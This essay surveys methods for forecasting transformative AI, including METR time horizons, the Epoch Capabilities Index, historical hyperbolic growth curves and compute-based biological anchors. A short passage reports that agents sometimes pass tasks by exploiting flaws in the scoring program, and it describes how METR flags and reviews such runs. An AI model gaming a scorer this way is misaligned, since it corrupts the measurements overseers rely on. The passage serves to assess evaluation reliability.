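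Farmer and Lafond tested the rule on the costs of 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and solar panels. Starting from each year in the records, they forecast later costs using only the few years before it, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, about as the formula predicts once it allows part of one year's shock to carry over into the next. This correction makes the predicted errors larger for forecasts of every length but hardly changes how they grow.

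The rule probably understates the error for AI because it assumes that the average growth rate never changes, and METR's doubling times suggest that it changed around 2024. At 20 years, the fast and slow projections differ by 45 doublings, about five times the typical error in the table. Most of that uncertainty is about which growth rate will hold, or whether any single rate will.

Long-run forecasts can still be right, but a forecaster needs a reason other than the time horizon, whether they predict an event for 2046 or say it can't happen before then.

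### Few long tasks, cheating and the choice of success rate

The measurements are least certain for the newest models, which matter most to the forecasts. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which moves a projected date by 11 months at the fast rate and by two years at the slow one. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

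Companies may also be training their models on the kinds of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then separated the leading models, most of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. Training on more such problems could help a model solve one or two more of these tasks, which would be enough to raise its horizon noticeably. The post doesn't claim that any company does this to look good on METR's chart, but argues that companies want these skills anyway, so the horizon may grow faster than AI's ability to do other work.

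In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion seems too strong. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same and the projected date would move by only one doubling time. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would make newer models appear to improve faster than they do. Such an error is possible because METR relied on estimated times for most long tasks.

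Cheating adds further uncertainty. An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, such as by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, then several people review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. Because there are so few long tasks, their decisions about a handful of runs can change a leading model's horizon. METR also removed some tasks in January because they were too easy to cheat on.

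The length of the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 14 hours at 50% success (METR later revised this to 12) but only about one hour at 80%. METR says the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* were less sure, because the 80% horizon appeared to have returned to its older, slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. Some suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. An AI that succeeds half the time may be very useful to a programmer who can run tests and discard bad attempts, but someone who can't easily check the result, or for whom a failure would do serious harm, needs a much higher rate.

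### A second trend: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It began to rise roughly twice as fast in early 2024, as the time horizon did, and has kept a steady pace since. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

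Among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's recent estimates.

The match between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both will rise if companies train their models to do well on tasks with checkable answers, even if the models haven't become better at anything else. The index's units are also arbitrary, so a rise of 280 points over the next 20 years would not by itself show how much more capable the models had become.

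Progress at one company can speed up without changing the steady overall trend. METR estimated in a November report that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Todd looked at earlier signs of this speedup in the spring and thought Anthropic might be catching up with OpenAI or have trained an unusually large model. His best guess, though, was that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics.

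### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use to find 80% horizons of about 9 minutes on Google's real research tasks and about 16 minutes on OpenAI's. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

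METR had expected some gap because the people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of about three unexplained for OpenAI. Real work also has unclear goals, other people to deal with and no automatic score, and METR found in its own studies that agents did worse under such conditions.

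A constant gap wouldn't delay a forecast by much. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 1.2 years at the fast rate and 2.7 at the slow rate, and Naam agrees that exponential growth soon makes up for differences of this kind. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. (Google has published figures for only one period, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from them.)

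We can check this roughly with the figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing a logistic curve through the two points for each month gives:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Time from October to reach 2,000 hours |
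|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | 4 years |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 20 years |

The same company's data can therefore support either a near-term or a long-run forecast, depending on how reliable the AI has to be. The doubling time on real research tasks is not far from METR's at a 50% success rate, but there is hardly any growth at 80%, as Naam says.

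The 20-year figure is very fragile, though. It extrapolates two decades from seven months of data, and it estimates 80% success from tasks on which agents succeeded less than half the time. If OpenAI's March figure for the longer tasks had been 10% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would be 28 minutes, and the horizon would seem to have shrunk by October. The 50% doubling time is less fragile, but it would also rise, from five months to eight.

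OpenAI also warned, according to iXBT, that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. This is probably the best reply to Naam. If researchers hand over harder work each month, the success rate can stay flat while the AI gets better. Giving every model the same tasks would avoid this problem, but that would be a benchmark, with the faults Naam criticizes.

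Success rates also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single horizon averages over these differences, and the tasks agents are worst at may delay a project for longer than you would expect from the average.

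Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's article against a critic who argued that exponential growth in METR's horizon and Epoch's index implies very short timelines. OpenAI's figures give Hanania a good reason to distrust a direct conversion from benchmark hours to hours of real work, but they are much weaker evidence that AI's progress on real work is slow.

### Work that nobody can score automatically

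METR's newest tasks address part of this dispute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update, which adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks, drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

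These skills matter a lot for the superhuman AI researcher, which has to choose good experiments as well as program them. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can quickly check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good one. A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon trend to predict when this milestone will arrive assumes that judgment will improve along with coding, or that a company can manage without much judgment.

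Some evidence suggests that judgment is improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". News reports disagree about how to read the newer models' rating, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar. Two verbal ratings a year apart can't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish.

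## Test dates drawn from long-run curves of population, output and computing

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to about 2,000 years of world population figures. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that the world population was still finite.

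This forecast had a big advantage over any extrapolation of METR's time horizon because its data covered about 30 times as many years as it projected ahead. Many long-run forecasts of a singularity use similar curves for population, world output or computing per dollar. The date forecast in 1960 has passed, so we can see where that curve went wrong and check the others for the same fault.

### Why the population forecast failed

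Von Foerster's team used 24 estimates of world population and arrived at this formula, where *t* is the year:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the number of years left halves. The formula typically came within about 7% of the estimates. The team calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the evidence of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They gave their own date a standard error of 5.5 years, which assumes they had the right kind of curve. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post with an interactive version of the model, points out that a curve with a slightly larger exponent, reaching infinity around 2100, also fits reasonably well.

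Von Foerster's team chose a hyperbola because they supposed that a larger human population would overcome more obstacles and grow faster. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, but people can communicate and cooperate. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population. The team's paper used the date to argue for birth control.

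The table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |

The forecast looked accurate for more than 30 years. Umpleby's 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* reported that the population was ahead of the forecast, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that it still was at the halfway point in 1994. But population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). From about 1980 the formula could hold only if the population grew faster than it ever had. Anyone who compared growth rates could have rejected the forecast then, about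 15 years before the population fell below the curve.

The forecast failed because a larger population no longer led to faster population growth. For most of history, better farming mainly fed more children. Galor and Weil (1998), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, call this the Malthusian regime, in which population rises in proportion to technology and output per person stays about the same. In the last century or so, people in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children.

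### Kremer's explanation of the curve

The economist Michael Kremer explained why population might have followed a hyperbola until then. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two assumptions:

1. Any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger population has more inventors and everyone benefits from each invention. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
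2. Technology limits population. When people learn to grow more food, their numbers rise until they are living near subsistence again.

Together these make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. Suppose a population of one billion is growing by 1% a year. It will grow by 2% a year when it reaches two billion, and by 4% at four billion. The first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25 and the next 12.5, so the modeled population becomes infinite after 100 years. In a model like this, the number of years left is always 1 divided by the current annual growth rate.

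Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to a million years BC and found that the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population over most of that time. He also compared societies that could not exchange technology, and found that those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is better evidence for the loop than the shape of the curve, which could have other causes.

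The second assumption stopped holding. People still have ideas that raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more people.

### Hanson's growth modes

World output can keep rising even if population doesn't, so it may be a better guide to the future. The economist Robin Hanson treated its history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth separated by jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), the last version of his paper, covers two million years. In a draft from May of that year, Hanson used 54 data points to find three modes of growth, and compared them with an earlier one, the growth of animal brains.

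| Mode | Doubling time | How many times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

If the next jump is about as large as one of these, a factor of 144, 152 or 246, the world economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to one to two weeks. (The final version gives days instead.) Hanson thought this might happen within a century, because each mode had lasted for only a limited number of doublings.

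Three jumps are very little evidence, and the first one compares brain size with economic output. The 6.3 years is also an estimate of the doubling time that growth was approaching. The economy was doubling about every 15 years at the time, and the draft puts the middle of the change from farming to industry in 2020. At that midpoint the model's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year, so the economy has also grown more slowly than this curve predicted.

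Hanson's date also depended on which model he used. On 1 June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used a model of saving and investment to put a switch to fast growth about 150 years away. Four days later, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he used growth modes and said the switch might come within about 50 years.

He had also tried a hyperbola. It fitted the draft's data worse than the growth modes did, with an average error of 10% instead of 1.7%, and it reached infinity in 2004.

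### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a more careful version of the hyperbola that includes random shocks such as plagues and wars. Without the shocks, the model is

growth rate = *s* × (world output)^*B*

where *s* and *B* are constants estimated from the data. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, much as in Kremer's model of population. Any *B* above 0 leads to an infinity. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

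Roodman's data start in 10,000 BC with an output of $1.6 billion (4 million people times $400 each, in 1990 dollars) and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. He ran the fitted model 10,000 times from the first data point, and actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. When the model starts from 2019, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), posted in May 2026, still gives 2047. He contrasts this with a more conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

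The 16 years allow for random shocks and for errors in the estimated constants, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Von Foerster's 5.5 years had the same limitation.

We can also apply the check that the population forecast failed to Roodman's equation. Leaving out the shocks, the number of years left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by (*B* × the growth rate). For that to happen in 2047, output needed to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. The actual rate was 3.7%, which puts the infinity 50 years away, in about 2069. World output in 2019 was roughly where population had been in the mid-1990s, still close to its curve but growing only a little over half as fast as the curve implied.

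Roodman ran a similar test himself. He fitted the model to the data up to each date, then compared the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low. The model therefore underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth.

Even so, he thinks the model should be taken seriously, because ordinary economic assumptions lead to the same kind of growth. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it reinvests enough to double everything except technology, output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each produces twice as much. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest:

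- If technology never improves, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8.
- If output also pays for better technology, it goes 1, 4, 36, 1,764.

Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that this kind of growth is unstable and could end in a collapse as well as a boom. When his model included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash.

### Poor ancient data and separate growth spurts

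All these curves depend on figures for periods with very few records. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found very little support in archaeological data for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but he argued that a single change from one kind of economy to another explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does. If so, the apparent hyperbola is a few separate growth spurts, and we have less reason to expect another spurt.

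Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied and accepted much of the criticism of the data. One of his calculations shows that the evidence for accelerating growth before 1500 depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 0, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it about 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier 10,000 years, which is quite believable, and the evidence for acceleration before 1500 mostly disappears.

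Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer assumptions than three separate exponentials and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same as continuous acceleration. He also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, so those data are consistent with plain exponential growth.

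Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent is 1, but Roodman pointed out in the comments on his post that any exponent above 0 eventually gives an infinity. Roodman was open to the idea of separate growth spurts, though he doubted that it makes a singularity less likely. If Hanson is right and the next spurt doubles the economy in weeks, the one after that might follow within days. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also discusses whether a history of separate spurts would mean that a faster one could still come.

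Garfinkel's criticism of the data seems right to me, and it weakens any date calculated from the ancient part of the curve. It is a much weaker argument against growth accelerating again, which could happen whichever description of the past is correct.

### Slower growth since the 1960s, and what AI could change

The slowdown is a more direct problem for these dates because it appears in the best data. Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the second took 600. Each later doubling took no longer than the one before, down to 15 years for the one that ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) finds that output began to depart from its hyperbolic curve around 1950 and population around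 1963.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, argued that the acceleration and the slowdown have the same explanation. His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) points out that for most of the last 10,000 years, people could use extra output to increase labour, capital and technology together. Once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer increased labour. His post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that when new ideas keep getting harder to find, even steady exponential growth needs a growing population. Under such models, it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880.

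If AI systems could do the work of researchers, the economy could again turn output into researchers by building more computers. More output would then pay for more AI labour, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Davidson's explanation makes another acceleration plausible even if the old curve did not continue through the 20th century.

It also means that Roodman's 2047 could be the date of that acceleration only by coincidence. The date depends on when AI can replace researchers, and 12,000 years of output figures contain no evidence about that.

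### Kurzweil's curve of computing per dollar

Kurzweil's dates come from a curve with much better data. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 buys, starting around 1900. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used it in two ways:

- **2029:** He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. He then allowed until 2029 for the software to reach human level.
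- **2045:** He expected $1,000 to buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second by then, as much as ten billion brains. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it buys a billion times that amount. The machines built in that year would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is when the curve reaches a billion, the level at which he thought the change would be profound. The curve doesn't reach infinity or do anything else unusual that year, and a different level would have given a different date.

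Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ takes about 33 doublings. To fit them between 2020 and 2045, computing per dollar has to double every nine months on average. If it doubled every year, it would reach the target in 2053, and if it doubled every two years, in 2086. Kurzweil thought the doubling time would keep shrinking because it had already fallen from about three years early in the 20th century to about one year by the century's end.

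This is why he preferred double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate also increases exponentially. Ordinary exponential growth adds the same number of digits every decade, whereas double-exponential growth roughly doubles the number of digits at regular intervals. A number might grow from 100 to 10,000 in one interval and to 100 million in the next. It never becomes infinite, which fit Kurzweil's doubts about a mathematical singularity.

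Ord shows that a double-exponential curve differs only slightly from one that reaches infinity. A quantity *A* grows double-exponentially when it increases at a rate proportional to *A* × log(*A*). If we raise the logarithm to any power above 1, even 1.01, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. We could hardly distinguish the two curves using a century of noisy price data. This distinction matters less for Kurzweil's dates than whether the doubling time is still shrinking, because his dates depend on reaching a particular level of computing, not an infinite one.

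His curve also has a loop behind it. Better computers help engineers design the next generation, and cheaper computing attracts more customers and investment. Roodman notes that chip improvements have become more expensive, but that the world has never had more money to spend on them. This loop is under strain but hasn't broken the way the population loop did.

Even if hardware had followed the curve exactly, the 2029 date would still depend on Kurzweil's guess about software. As of October 2026, he had kept to that date since 1999. Recent progress in AI makes the guess look much better than it did in 2005, but that evidence comes from AI systems themselves, not from the price of computing.

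### Check the loop before accepting the date

A long-run curve supports a date only if the process that produced the curve is still running. One way to test this is to check each link in the feedback loop behind the curve. For population, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food led to more people. The last link stopped holding in the 1960s. Forecasters should have stopped using the curve to predict dates then, even though the population stayed above it for another 30 years.

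AI labour has been proposed as a way to restore the missing link in the feedback loop that once accelerated world output. Suppose it does so in 2035, when the economy is growing by 3% a year, and growth then accelerates as it did in the past, with Roodman's exponent of 0.55. The curve would reach infinity 1 / (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61, years later, in 2096. Explosive growth of 30% a year would arrive about six years before that. Even if the loop restarts soon, then, this calculation puts the singularity decades away.

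Anyone who forecasts a singularity within a few years has to argue that the new loop is much faster than the old one. There is good reason to think it could be, since a company can copy a trained AI in minutes, while a child takes more than 20 years to become a researcher. Li and colleagues say hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, in which AI systems improve AI systems directly. Forecasters have to estimate the speed of that loop by studying AI research, because no past workforce could be copied.

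## Check how much computing a forecast needs and when its growth must slow

Kurzweil based his date for human-level AI on when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when someone could afford to train such an AI, since training takes far more computing than running the AI afterwards. Her report on "biological anchors" became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. We can apply her method to any forecast that relies on more computing by asking how much computing the predicted event needs, how fast the supply grows and how long that growth can last.

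### The biological anchors method

In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy double every 2.5 years instead of every 25. That is growth of about 32% a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. Her date is for when a developer could afford to train such an AI, so the growth would come later.

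The method has four steps:

1. **Computing needed.** Estimate how many operations (single calculations) it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knows, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, the "anchors". The main ones start from the computing power of a human brain and vary the length of the tasks the AI has to learn from. The most extreme one counts all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, almost all of it in nematode worms.
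2. **Better algorithms.** Estimate how quickly new methods reduce that number.
3. **Hardware cost.** Project how many operations a dollar will buy.
4. **Willingness to spend.** Project how much a developer would pay for one training run.

The forecast date is when a developer can buy more operations than are needed. The last three steps together give the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

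OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) describes the remaining gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement near 10³⁵ operations. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year, closing that gap takes 30 years. That gives 2050, the median that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes to Cotra's report.

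Two years later, Cotra (2022) put her median at about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Part of the change came from a lower threshold, since she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. The difference between the two medians therefore reflects more than an expectation of faster AI progress.

### Which inputs were wrong

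Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. Her main error was to assume that better algorithms would cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Epoch AI later estimated a factor of 3.

Cotra based her figure mostly on one paper about AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The computing needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold drop each year. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody had a transformative AI to work on. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input.

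Astral Codex Ten says that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, whereas Cotra had expected 3.6. At that rate, it would grow by twelve factors of ten in under 12 years. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reworks Tom Davidson's later version of the model, uses growth of about 12 times a year instead of 2.5. Davidson's version also allows for AI's help with research. Its median was 2043, but Epoch AI's figures bring it forward to 2030.

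Events have not confirmed 2030, though. The corrected model still relies on a guess about how much computing a transformative AI needs, and nobody can check that guess until someone builds one. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten answers a similar criticism by pointing out that the result barely changes if we keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days. That shows the strange anchors did little damage, but the remaining one could still be wrong by several factors of ten.

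The report also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median in today's forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for using single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. Using a range for each input would have given early dates more probability.

### How much the date moves when growth slows

In September 2025, Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest runs have been growing 4 to 5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose they keep growing 5 times a year and algorithms don't improve:

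- **A need of 10³⁰** is 2,000 times the starting point. Developers reach it after 4.7 years, in 2030.
- **A need of 10³⁵** is 200 million times the starting point. Developers reach it after 11.9 years, in 2037.
- **A need of 10³⁵ with slower growth after 2030** takes much longer. By the end of 2030 the largest run is 2.5 × 10³⁰ operations, which leaves a factor of 40,000. At 1.6 times a year, developers reach it in 2053.

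The rate of 1.6 is an assumption, but two published figures can replace it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A developer that already uses most of the world's AI chips couldn't increase its computing power much faster than that. If spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as the cost-effectiveness of chips, which Epoch AI says improves by about 30% a year.

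Algorithms will probably keep improving too. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* forecasts a threefold gain each year even if spending levels off. With hardware also improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years.

Algorithmic progress may itself depend on computing, however, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that only the computing available for experiments limits this progress. In their model, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of computing. If algorithms improve threefold a year when computing grows fivefold a year, they would improve only 1.2-fold a year if computing grew 1.3-fold.

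The table gives the year in which developers reach the equivalent of 10³⁵ operations with 2025 algorithms.

| Growth of computing after 2030 | Algorithms don't improve | Algorithms keep improving 3 times a year | Algorithms slow down with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 2037 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2.5 times a year | 2042 | 2033 | 2034 |
| 1.6 times a year (assumed) | 2053 | 2034 | 2037 |
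| 1.3 times a year | 2071 | 2034 | 2041 |

A forecaster who expects flat spending after 2030 could therefore defend 2034, 2041 or 2071, depending on whether better algorithms need more computing. A forecast that covers only chips and money leaves out that assumption, which is the most important one.

Whitfill and colleagues also applied their forecasting model to METR's time horizon. Using OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, they found that an AI would complete month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. They had checked one part of the forecasting model on two families of open models, in which the time horizon rose roughly as a power of training computing over about a 10,000-fold range.

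The model doesn't explain why the time horizon began growing faster around 2024, because OpenAI's computing had grown at a fairly constant rate since 2018. Reinforcement learning probably contributed, and something like it could speed up growth again. I'd treat the four- and seven-year delays as a rough indication of how much a slowdown could matter, since the actual delays could be much shorter or longer.

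### Chips, money and power

Chip production seems able to support the growth assumed up to 2030, or close to it. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply would allow a training run of about 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The central figure implies growth of about 4 times a year from September 2025 to the end of 2030.

Leading companies have so far grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the whole industry.

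AI companies and their suppliers will be spending close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres by the end of 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the industry's computing, increasing their computing 4 times a year would require this spending to more than double annually. Doubling alone would take it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $16 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of current world output. An economy could afford such growth for long only if AI had already transformed it.

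There was little sign of a money shortage in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips involved, agreed to cover part of the losses if the tenants stop paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom backs, but wanted 8.5% on a smaller part that it doesn't back. By November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually, while OpenAI's was growing threefold. These deals make a slowdown in 2027 for lack of money less likely, but they don't help much with the $16 trillion.

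Electricity sets a limit at about the same time. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If it has 12 gigawatts by the end of that year and keeps tripling its capacity every year, it will need 324 by the end of 2030, compared with the roughly 500 that the whole United States uses on average.

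Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will build in steps, waiting to see what each one earns before paying for the next. Training text may also run short. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations could use 400 trillion tokens (word fragments), more than an entire public archive of the web contained before 2023. But developers can repeat text several times, and reinforcement learning doesn't depend on text in the same way.

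### When growth is likely to slow

Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow before growth in computing does. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with at most a little in 2026. He thought companies could still expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computing as pre-training, the earlier stage when a model learns from large amounts of text, and could then afford roughly another tenfold. After that, more computing would still help, but he guessed it might matter about half as much as before. He also warned that benchmarks could hide some of the slowdown because their answers are checkable.

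Forecasters with much earlier dates also expect growth in computing to slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the likely start of the slowdown around 2029. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, slower growth in computing and staff moves the forecast of an intelligence explosion from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The delay is short because most of the growth the forecast requires comes before the slowdown.

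All of these arguments are compatible with AI continuing to improve. Even with flat spending, companies add to the chips they already have, newer chips do more for the same price, and researchers keep finding better methods.

### Why the hazard rate falls afterwards

Suppose a forecaster is sure that enough computing will produce the event but doesn't know how much is enough. On a logarithmic scale, she thinks the amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between that used by the largest training run at the end of 2026 and 10 billion times as much. Each tenfold increase in the largest run then adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the event has happened. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, it covers 0.7 of a tenfold increase on that scale, which adds 7 points a year. Growth of 1.3 times a year adds about 1 point.

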